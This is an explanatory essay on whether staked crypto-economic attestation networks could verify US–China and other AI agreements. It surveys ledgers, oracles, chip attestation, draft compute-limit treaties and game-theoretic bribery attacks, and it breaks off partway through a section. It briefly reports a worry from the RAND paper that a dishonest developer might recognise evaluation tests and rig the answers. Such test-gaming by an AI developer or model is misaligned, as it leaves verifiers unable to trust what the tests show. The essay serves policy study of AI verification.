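# Can crypto-economic attestation networks verify compliance with AI agreements?

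## How a staked attestation network would report on AI

A crypto-economic attestation network is a way to settle questions of fact among parties who do not trust each other. Independent reporters answer a question, such as what a share price was at noon, and put down a deposit with each answer. Reporters lose some or all of their deposit if others judge their answer false, and otherwise earn a fee. Many computers keep a shared record of the outcome. These networks already supply prices and sports results to automated financial contracts. It is an open question whether rival governments could also use one to check that each is keeping an agreement on AI.

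The agreements are at an early stage. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Two months later their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work. Research on checking stricter promises is further along. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which vary in maturity.

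A single search of recent preprints found no staked network that verifies an international AI agreement, only general studies of verification. One of these, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible and that physical inspection can often replace them. Evidence on staked networks therefore has to come from their components and from similar uses elsewhere.

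### What a rival government cannot see

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training is the long calculation that sets these weights by repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting them. Inference is using the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both need specialised AI chips, and frontier models need them in large numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, counts AI work as large-scale when it occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The paper bases verification on chips because electricity has too many other uses to be a good marker of AI work, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

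A satellite may locate a large data centre, but the same chips can train a forbidden model, serve a permitted chatbot or run a calculation unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues point out that testing a company's public products misses every model in private use, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and rig the answers. Foreign inspectors would learn more if they had access to the machines, but the weights, data and code inside are the developer's most valuable secrets, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

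Verification schemes start with a declaration in which the prover, the party that claims to comply, reports which chips it has and what it used them for. The verifier then checks the report. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations Scientific Advisory Board, says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. It lists hard-to-falsify audit trails and hardware attestation among the possible mechanisms. A staked network would try to combine these two mechanisms.

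### Ledgers, oracles and deposits

A ledger, or blockchain, is a record that many computers share and that no single party can quietly alter. It groups entries into blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, its block no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Some ledgers are open to anyone, but governments would probably want a permissioned ledger, which admits only named members.

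Neither open nor permissioned ledgers are strictly immutable. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains that anyone who controls most of the resources for producing blocks on an open ledger can replace recent ones. The consortium in charge of a permissioned ledger can replace any number of blocks. Users can also agree to undo the effects of past transactions. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from a faulty program on the Ethereum ledger, and a clear majority of users moved to a new version of the ledger that returned the money.

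The faulty program was a smart contract, which is code on a ledger that moves money or changes records when set conditions are met. Every computer that runs the contract must reach the same result, so the contract cannot look anything up on the internet. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that a website might return one answer now and another a second later. The computers would then reach different results.

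An oracle is the service that brings outside facts in. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of research on the two fields, describe a common design in which a committee of reporters fetches data separately and a program combines the answers and discards outliers. If dishonest members stay below some fraction, for instance a third, the combined answer faithfully repeats the source. It may still be wrong. An oracle can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but it cannot show that it rained. (One of the survey's two editors, Ari Juels, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose business is oracles, which makes the survey's frankness about their limits more telling.)

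Deposits are meant to keep the reporters honest. A reporter's deposit is called its stake, and taking some or all of it as a penalty is called slashing. Many ledgers already slash the stakes of the computers that maintain them. Misconduct is easy to prove there, because if a computer signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures are enough evidence. A false report about a data centre leaves no such proof on the ledger, so someone has to decide whether the report was false before the contract can take the deposit. Networks usually leave that decision to the other reporters or to a vote of people who hold the network's tokens.

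### The evidence reporters would work from

The network's reports would draw on evidence from five techniques. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. A developer can publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. This commits the developer to those weights, because if it later produces a different file, the hashes will not match.

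Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A thief who copies the secret key can sign as well as the owner.

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement of which hardware and code it is running, and others can check the signature remotely. The chip has a trusted execution environment, a part built to run code that the machine's owner cannot read or change.

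In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps a log of saved training states and data, and someone else re-runs parts of the training to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool such partial re-runs as an unsolved research problem.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, for example that a committed model really produced a given output, which reveals nothing else about it. In theory it suits suspicious states best, because it requires no trust in a chip maker, but generating the proof takes a lot of computation. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a simple network with about 18 million parameters took roughly a minute on a high-end server, and they judge frontier language models to be several orders of magnitude beyond what is feasible. By comparison, running a model of 8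 billion parameters under NVIDIA's version of trusted execution adds less than 7% of overhead. For now, a network reporting on large AI systems would therefore have to rely on signed statements from chips.

### Why the contract cannot do the checking

The network needs reporters because a smart contract can't check a large model's calculations directly. Every computer on the ledger repeats every calculation, so ledgers charge for computation and cap it, and a large model far exceeds the cap. In the usual workaround, which Allen and colleagues describe, someone does the calculation elsewhere and posts the result with a deposit. The contract accepts the result unless another party disputes it in time.

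The contract can settle some disputes without redoing the whole calculation. Both sides commit to a full log of their intermediate results, and the contract compares the two logs at the halfway point. If the logs match there, they diverge in the second half; otherwise, they diverge in the first. The contract then repeats the comparison within that half. For a calculation with a trillion steps, about forty halvings narrow the dispute to a single step. The contract can run that step itself, and the party that got it wrong loses its deposit.

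The Arbitrum and Optimism systems use this method for ordinary financial transactions, but AI is harder. The method needs two honest runs to give identical results, but AI chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the sums, so two honest runs can differ slightly. Researchers have proposed forcing a fixed order or tolerating small differences. Allen and colleagues expect training to be harder than inference because it involves far more computation, memory and data. The procedure also assumes that both sides have the inputs, and a state is unlikely to give a rival its training data so that the rival can dispute a result.

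The survey raises the possibility of slashing the stake of AI developers who fail to prove that they trained a model as agreed, but it adds that verifiable training lags far behind what state-of-the-art models would require.

### One report from end to end

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to give notice before training a model above a certain size. Country A declares that 10,000 chips at one site ran inference throughout March, serving an existing model to customers.

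Each chip signs a statement giving the system software it started with, the hash of the program it ran, and how long it ran it. Anyone who relies on the statement has to trust whoever designed and made the chip because, as Allen and colleagues note, nothing in the protocol stops a manufacturer from working with a spy agency to issue valid signatures for a fake device. That will worry a country that buys its chips from a rival. Anyone relying on the statement also has to trust whoever has physical custody of the chip. Trusted execution environments mainly protect against software attacks, so commercial users rely on the cloud company to keep intruders away from the machines. In this example, Country A fills the cloud company's role, but it is also the party under suspicion.

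Next, the statements go to the reporters, while only a hash of them goes onto the ledger, so that A's commercial details stay private. The reporters check the signatures against the manufacturer's list of keys, compare the program with the one A declared, and add up the hours. Each then posts an answer, such as "consistent with the declaration", and a deposit. Here B has to trust that enough of the reporters are honest and free from pressure. It should also ask how many separate pieces of evidence they have, because ten honest reporters who check the same signature will all be wrong if someone has stolen the chips' keys.

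A dispute period follows, in which anyone the rules admit may put down a deposit and assert a different answer. If nobody does, the first answer stands. The lack of a challenge is informative only if someone outside A has the evidence and a reason to look at it. Even then, B's intelligence service may know the answer is false but keep quiet, for instance to protect an informant. If B does object, a panel or a vote of token holders decides, and both countries must trust those people too.

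The ledger then records the outcome. If A and B each run some of the computers that keep it, neither can rewrite the entry unnoticed, though whoever controls the whole consortium still could. This step probably requires the least trust of any in the process.

Finally, the smart contract moves the money according to the rule written into it. If the rule penalizes whoever loses the vote, it will penalize an honest reporter who was outvoted just as it would a liar. The deposits belong to the reporters, so the contract takes nothing from Country A unless A has put down a stake of its own. The agreement has to set out what B may do about a violation.

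### Unaltered, true and complete

Descriptions of ledger-based verification often conflate three claims about a record: that nobody altered it, that it was true when made, and that nothing is missing from it.

Ledgers are good for showing that nobody altered a record. If A and B disagree in 2030 about what A declared in 2027, a shared ledger with hashes of the original documents should settle the question, subject to the caveats about who controls the ledger.

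The ledger does not show whether the declaration was true in 2027. Yaga and colleagues observe that a ledger can hold input from people and sensors with no way to tell whether that input reflects real events. If an entry is false, the ledger preserves it anyway. Signatures help less than one might expect. Allen and colleagues give the example of a camera that signs every photograph it takes. If someone uses it to photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the signature correctly shows that the camera took the photograph, but a viewer who concludes that the scene was real is mistaken. A chip's signature has the same weakness, since it can show which program ran without showing whether the program was what A said it was.

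Completeness is even harder to verify. Baker and colleagues require declarations to be both correct and complete, where complete means that the verifier knows about every chip and that every use of those chips is declared. For a known site, the verifier can at least compare the declared work with what the chips there could have done in the time. A hidden site sends no statements, so the reporters have nothing to check, nobody has anything to dispute, and the ledger looks the same as if the site did not exist.

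Baker and colleagues also argue that a cheating state will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so a verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. By that reasoning, a staked network that judged every declared job correctly would add little if a state could move the forbidden work to an undeclared data centre.

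## What proposed AI agreements would need checked

No agreement in force in December 2026 appears to limit how large an AI model a country may train or how it may deploy one. The United States and China have mainly agreed to talk. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that, besides the incident channel, the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in September, with the next exchange due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", because President Trump dislikes the term "AI".

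Trump and Xi differ on whether to go further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relies on a television interview with the US Treasury Secretary for its account of their understanding about military AI. Without a detailed text, reporters would have nothing to compare a country's conduct with, so one has to look to proposals for rules specific enough to check.

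### A draft treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. To prevent that, four MIRI researchers have written a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The researchers concede that the political will for this does not exist yet.

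Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the amount of arithmetic used in training. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model that takes more than 10²³. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to report it beforehand, show the code and data to the coalition's technical staff, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, ten times the proposed limit.

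The draft requires countries to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared and monitored facility, because inspectors can count chips but can't count operations from outside a building. (The H100 is an NVIDIA data-centre chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Within 120 days, each country would hand over a register of these chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the coalition certified their destruction.

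The number 16 is based partly on how long a small group would take to break the rules. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned threshold of 10²⁴. If speed grows in proportion to the number of chips, 1,000 H100s would cross that threshold in about 12 days, and 10,000 in a little over one day. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For anyone to stop a run at a hidden mid-sized site, evidence of it would have to reach the coalition within days.

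At declared sites, the coalition would also check what the chips were doing. The draft lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, features built into chips, re-runs of declared work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If none of these gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. The coalition could also restrict the equipment. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would let a site serve an existing model while making it hard to train a new one.

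A network fed mainly by signed reports from chips would fall short of this. Scher and colleagues argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot rule out misuse of a chip unless they know where it is. They describe remote attestation as at an early stage and point out that someone with hidden chips could decline to install the firmware it depends on.

The 16-chip rule was also hard to write. Its first version counted computing power but not memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cheater could have spread a training run over thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit. The draft already prohibited this, but a cheater caught with one such group could have denied that it was part of anything bigger. MIRI's fix was to cover any group with more than 1,280 GB of high-speed memory, whatever its computing power.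 MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of cheating and forces the cheater to use five times as many groups. The exact figures deserve some caution because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested sizes. Still, the change makes a reporter's job easier, since memory is much easier to measure than the owner's intent.

The draft is weaker on who decides. A country has five days to answer an inquiry. After that, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, can approve a short-notice "challenge inspection" or confirm a violation, but only by consensus. Read literally, this seems to let either country block a finding against itself. Both would keep watching each other with their own intelligence services, and the draft lets countries respond to credible evidence with measures that start with sanctions. Even so, using reporters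 whom neither country controls has some appeal, though they would need access to the same sites.

### Disclosing what the chips are for

Two proposals from November 2026 begin with companies. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) suggests that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between, for example, AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see did what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. Lifland argues that nearly every rule short of switching the chips off depends on both checks. This includes rules that aren't about computing power, such as a required delay before a company uses a new model internally, because the company could break them on chips that nobody monitors.

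Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, when, on what type of chip and for how many chip-hours. Depending on the job, it also records the model, code or data involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, estimates how much capacity sat idle, and uses a mixture of AI and human judgement to decide which jobs were "capabilities" work, meaning work that helps to make AI more capable.
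3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as something else.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Once verification works, a company can promise to move computing power away from capabilities research and show that it has done so. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

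Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That figure is an estimate by the scheme's proponents, not the result of a trial audit. If it means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities might be using 26%. That error may be tolerable in a slowdown among companies, but it might not be in a treaty, because 6% of a national stock of a million chips is 60,000, enough for a large secret project.

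Capabilities work is also hard to define, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define it precisely. Two competent reporters could read the same log and disagree in good faith about whether an experiment was safety research, and in a staked network the outvoted reporter could lose a deposit.

Companies also face consequences that states do not. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move them somewhere with stronger liability, such as financial reporting. A government that misreports to a rival has no comparable regulator above it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless recommends moving from domestic to international pacing as early as feasible. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests a simpler priority for international inspectors, auditing the jobs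 that use the most computing power.

### Four claims to verify

RAND's researchers tried to set out the whole checking problem independently of any one treaty. Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses and adapted it to AI chips. They divide compliance into four claims:

1. Declared work is what the country says it is. The chips really did the training, inference or non-AI work in the declaration.
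2. Declared work has the properties that the rules require. A country may honestly declare a model that never got a required approval, or training data that includes prohibited biological sequences.
3. All large-scale use of known data centres is accounted for.
4. No hidden capacity exists, whether as undeclared chips inside a known data centre, as a separate site, or as a large collection of chips scattered over many places.

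If all four are true, it follows that the country has not broken the rules through large-scale use of AI chips. In the earlier example of Country A's 10,000 chips, Country B would want to know whether the chips ran the declared model, whether the agreement allowed that model, whether the site did anything else that month, and whether A had another site. The signed reports mostly help answer the first question and help somewhat with the third.

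The logic has a gap for small violations. A country could hide a modest amount of work at a declared site and a modest amount elsewhere, with neither large enough to count. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the agreement's overall threshold.

Not every agreement needs all four checks. If a country promises only to run a safety test on a particular model, the verifier doesn't need to search for secret data centres, but a promise not to do something is much harder to verify.

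The framework also takes the rules as given. A verifier may establish that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations without learning whether the model is safe, and Baker and colleagues treat writing better rules as an unsolved problem. Limits on computation would also need to be tightened as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after a year to give the same protection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences.

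### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues then look for evidence that could support the four claims. They group it into six "layers". Each layer could in principle cover all four claims, so a cheater who defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

Security features inside the chips form one layer. Secure boot, for example, lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software can record what the chip does. This layer gives the most detailed view, but the verifier has to trust the supplier, and countries might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

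A second layer is network taps, devices vetted by both sides that intercept the data passing between chips so that someone can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit some versions to existing equipment, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chips.

Analog sensors, such as power meters, provide a third. They give an estimate of how much computing a site did in total. Trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the declarations are accurate, and the verifier checks that the declared jobs add up to the total. Small jobs could disappear in the margin of error. (A later section covers experiments with such sensors.)

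The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. All have precedents and need little new technology. How well they would work is uncertain, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Secretly training a frontier model takes many people. A few people could run a finished model on a small scale, and Baker and colleagues do not expect these layers to work reliably in that case.

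Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical layers, both on-chip and off-chip, until researchers make substantial progress, whereas the layers based on people could offer some assurance fairly soon. This is a problem for a staked network because machine-signed data is the easiest evidence to pass to a group of reporters, but a capable state could currently fake it. A whistleblower's testimony might be available earlier, but sharing it with dozens of reporters could expose the whistleblower, and intelligence agencies are even less likely to share what they know.

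Confidentiality also limits how far reporters can check the technical evidence. Baker and colleagues want the tests to run where neither side can copy anything. One option is a small computing cluster that both countries have secured. A lot of information may enter it, but only a little may leave, such as "pass" or "fail". Reporters elsewhere would receive the result but could not reproduce it, so they would be vouching for the cluster and the people who guard it.

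Some results will be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, from asking for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some chips, or partial penalties. A network that can only report "compliant" or "not compliant" would fit badly into this process. It would do better with procedural questions, such as whether an inspector got through the gate by a certain date, which reporters can judge much more easily than what a model was for. As in nuclear non-proliferation, the parties could presume that a country which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, and an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation.

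### What states could verify now

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more sweeping study in the same month as RAND. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that:

- developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter as well as large ones;
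- algorithms may improve quickly, so a given number of chips could soon do much more;
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work;
- future treaties may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work if conditions turn out to be easier. Harack and colleagues then assessed several kinds of agreement under two scenarios, one in which states adopt them immediately and one in which states first spend five years preparing seriously.

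| Agreement | Verifiable if adopted immediately | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
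| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The training limits that MIRI wants fall under regulating computation in data centres. The understanding between Trump and Xi seems closest to the last row, so the most specific promise the two leaders have made about AI is also among the hardest to verify, because weapons move around and armies have strong reasons to keep outsiders away from them.

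Harack and colleagues describe two technical routes for checking data centres. One uses the confidential computing features that some leading chips already have, which let two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. The other adds new devices to the network to record hashes of all the traffic. In both cases, the country being checked later brings the real data to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. The parties check the data against the hashes and run the tests there, without either side seeing the other's secrets.

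These routes resemble RAND's layers, but Harack and colleagues, in the Oxford study, are more optimistic about timing. They think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused effort, while new features inside the chips would take years to spread. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since building a device is quicker than establishing that a capable state cannot fool it. Harack and colleagues also say that many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network route remain open, and their five-year forecast depends on political will that has not yet appeared.

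The proposals also set different size thresholds. RAND's framework starts at thousands of chips, and RAND says it may be practical to set the limit even higher, at hundreds of thousands. MIRI's draft starts at 16 chips. The Oxford assumptions about small sites and fast-improving algorithms favour a low limit, but every reduction multiplies the number of places to check. A network of reporters would have many more places to check under MIRI's limit, so success under RAND's limit would not show that the network could police MIRI's.

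### How much certainty is enough

No single observation can prove that a country has no secret data centre, but a search that finds nothing makes one less likely. Suppose Country B thinks there is a 10% chance that Country A has a secret site, and B's search would detect such a site 70% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. With a search that would detect the site only 20% of the time, it falls to about 8%. "We found nothing" would be a true report in both cases, so B also has to know how good the search was. A smart contract cannot determine that from the report alone, and if a hidden site is discovered years later, the reporters may have got their deposits back long before.

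Nuclear treaties have dealt with this partly by choosing rules that could be checked. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors could monitor the gates continuously and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile. The IAEA now collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and keeps over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Chips are harder to monitor because they are small and it is hard to tell from the outside what one can do.

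The people who negotiated these treaties did not expect certainty. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" of the missile treaty. Shultz defended the treaty by arguing that its successive layers of procedures were effective enough. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence in a claim as a level a verifier might accept.

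One reason to accept less than certainty is deterrence. Harack and colleagues consider a state that will cheat if it thinks it can get away with it. A moderate risk of exposure may deter such a state if the consequences are serious enough. They also say that more certainty takes more money, compromises security, causes delays and slows computing, and they leave it to states to decide how much of this to accept.

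The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has survived the arrival of several new nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues want an AI treaty that does not fail even once, because they compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that from a mass thermonuclear exchange. A remaining 3% chance of a secret site is alarming by that standard, but would probably be acceptable for an agreement that only requires countries to announce large training runs. The credibility of a staked network will therefore depend on which agreement it is used to verify.

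Across these proposals, a reporting system has to meet five requirements, whoever runs it.

| Requirement | What it asks of a reporting system | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Reporters can examine the sites, chips and records, or have good reason to trust equipment that does | Chips whose location no outsider knows, which Scher and colleagues think remote attestation cannot cover |
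| Completeness | All large-scale work at known sites adds up, and a search capable of finding hidden sites has found none | Thousands of small groups of chips, each below the limit for registration |
| Confidentiality | Results leave the test site, but weights, data and code do not | Outside reporters who see only "pass" or "fail" and cannot repeat the test |
| Resistance to a determined state | The evidence holds up even though the suspect controls the building, employs the staff and can pressure witnesses | On-chip and off-chip checks, which Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round for now |
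| Rules clear enough to judge in time | Reporters can compare what they see with a written limit or deadline while a response is still useful | "Capabilities" work, which Dean and Larsen cannot define crisply, or a banned run that 10,000 chips finish in little more than a day |

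## Economic theory: when staked reporters gain by telling the truth

All five requirements depend on reporters passing on what they find. In a staked network they do it for money, so the network works only if honest reports pay better than false ones.

A smart contract can't verify whether a report is true, so the simplest networks pay reporters for agreeing with each other. Several reporters answer the same question separately. Those who match the majority earn a reward, and those who don't may lose part of their deposit. This is a Schelling game, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people who can't communicate often still settle on whichever answer stands out. The truth usually stands out, and a reporter who expects the others to tell it earns the most by telling it too.

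Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own answer while everyone else's stays the same. Truth is one equilibrium of this game, but so is any other answer that everyone expects. If each reporter thinks the rest will say "compliant" whatever the evidence shows, then "compliant" pays. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described the reliance on mutual expectations as new and untested. (Vitalik Buterin founded Ethereum, so he was hardly hostile to the idea.)

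Deposits don't remove the problem, because an honest reporter who is outvoted can lose money too. Eigen Labs, the company behind the EigenLayer staking system, calls this "tyranny-of-majority" in the white paper for its EIGEN token.

### Peer prediction

Paying reporters to agree with each other can reward false reports even when nobody conspires. *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, a 2005 paper about online reviews by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser, gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. If you have a bad experience, the product is probably bad, but the next customer still has about a 54% chance of a good experience. If the website pays you for matching the next customer's review, you can therefore expect to earn more by saying your experience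 was good.

Inspectors could face the same temptation. If most declarations are true, a reporter who finds a sign of cheating may still expect the other reporters to have found nothing, so a reward for agreeing with them would encourage the reporter to keep quiet.

Miller and colleagues proposed paying for prediction instead. The system takes your review and works out what it implies about the next one. After a good review it forecasts a 71% chance that the next will be good, and after a bad review 54%. It then pays you according to how well the forecast turned out, using a proper scoring rule, a formula that on average gives the most to whoever supplies the true probabilities. One such rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Under that rule, the unhappy customer scores −0.69 on average by telling the truth and −0.76 by lying. (Scores closer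 to zero are better, and the website can add a constant so that nobody has to pay.)

This method, called peer prediction, needs a lot of information. Whoever runs it has to know how common good products are and how often good and bad ones disappoint, and the reviewers have to share those beliefs. Truth-telling is also only one of several equilibria, since a reviewer who expects everyone else to always write "good" does best by writing "good" too.

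Later researchers weakened some of these assumptions. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed giving people many similar questions, rewarding two people for agreeing on the same question, and subtracting the rate at which they agree on unrelated ones. Anyone who always gives the same answer then earns nothing extra. An agreement that covers a few large data centres may not produce enough similar questions for this method.

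In 2016, Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown identified a problem that is harder to fix: reporters can coordinate on a clue that takes little effort to check, as if students marking each other's essays all went by length. Their reports then agree, just as they might if everyone had done the work. The researchers found that a simpler scheme, which compares some reports with a trusted answer and pays a flat fee for the others, does better than a large class of peer-prediction methods. In an AI agreement, the trusted answer would have to come from something like an inspection that both countries accept, and countries that can arrange one need the network less.

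### What a lie has to cost

Designers of staked systems usually set aside the question of what reporters believe and ask whether an attack would make money. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, define the two amounts to compare. The cost of corruption is the least that an attacker must spend or lose to attack successfully, including bribes and forfeited deposits. The profit from corruption is the most that the attacker could gain, including from side bets on the market's reaction. The system counts as economically safe if

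cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

Deb and colleagues at Eigen Labs apply this to ledgers. In the type they study, an attacker who wants the ledger to confirm two conflicting histories needs validators holding a third of the total stake to sign both, and slashing would then destroy that third. Ethereum had about $33 billion staked in June 2023, so the cost of corruption was about $11 billion. The assets on the ledger were worth about $410 billion.

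They argue that the gap is less alarming than it looks, because users undo most of what the attacker did when they agree on which history is genuine. The attacker keeps only what has already left the ledger, such as dollars that an exchange paid out before anyone noticed the conflict. A false report about an AI site is more like that payout than like an ordinary ledger entry, because correcting the record later does not untrain the model.

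The cost of corruption also depends on whether the network can confiscate particular people's deposits. Deb and colleagues show why the prospect of a crash in the token's price, which some designers have hoped would be enough, may not keep holders honest. If an attack succeeds and the token becomes worthless, holders who refused the bribe lose as much as those who took it, so each does better by taking it. In their model, even a tiny bribe is enough, so the cost of corruption is close to zero.

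The penalty is also zero if guilty reporters have already withdrawn their deposits. Ledgers handle old forgeries by rejecting any rival history that appears after a cut-off of weeks or months. An AI agreement could not sensibly use such a cut-off, because year-old evidence of a secret data centre would still matter.

### The P + epsilon argument

In January 2015 Buterin published an argument, which he credits to the computer scientist Andrew Miller, that an attacker might not have to pay the bribe at all. Suppose reporters vote on a false claim. Honest reporters vote 0, and anyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, P. The attacker wants the result to be 1, and promises to pay everyone who votes 1 slightly more than P, written P + ε, but only if 1 loses.

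| | You vote 0 (the truth) | You vote 1, no bribe on offer | You vote 1, bribe on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote 0 | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others vote 1 | 0 | P | P |

Without the bribe, your best vote depends on how you expect the others to vote. The bribe makes voting 1 pay more in both rows, so you should vote 1 even if you are sure the attacker will fail. Everyone else reasons the same way, so 1 wins and the attacker owes nothing.

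The argument holds only if voters believe the promise, which the attacker could back with a smart contract, a trusted third party or a reputation. The attacker must also be able to afford to pay everybody if the plan fails, and voters must care only about money. Buterin noted that Bitcoin has the same flaw in theory. If the network pays 25 bitcoins for adding to the winning version of the ledger, an attacker can promise 25.01 to anyone who adds to a losing one. Bitcoin had survived anyway. Buterin suggested that enough people may behave honestly to make attackers doubt they would succeed, in which case voting schemes might survive too.

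Later research gives little reason to think that bribery is impractical. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) includes working code for bribery contracts aimed at Ethereum and calculates that, in one attack, the best bribe would be 9.23 ether, or about $34,000, for each validator (one of the computers that maintain the ledger). Having many small participants does not necessarily help. Newman's *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* shows that they can be cheaper to bribe than a few large ones, because each bears little of the damage and thinks its own choice will hardly affect the outcome. A network that recruits thousands of reporters for the sake of independence could have the same weakness.

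### Three replies

One reply is to make reporters risk more money as a dispute grows. Buterin describes a version from Paul Sztorc, another designer of such systems, in which reporters put down large deposits and risk more of them the more evenly the vote splits. In a near tie, reporters on the losing side lose their whole deposits, so the attacker has to promise each reporter more than a full deposit, not just more than the reward for one vote.

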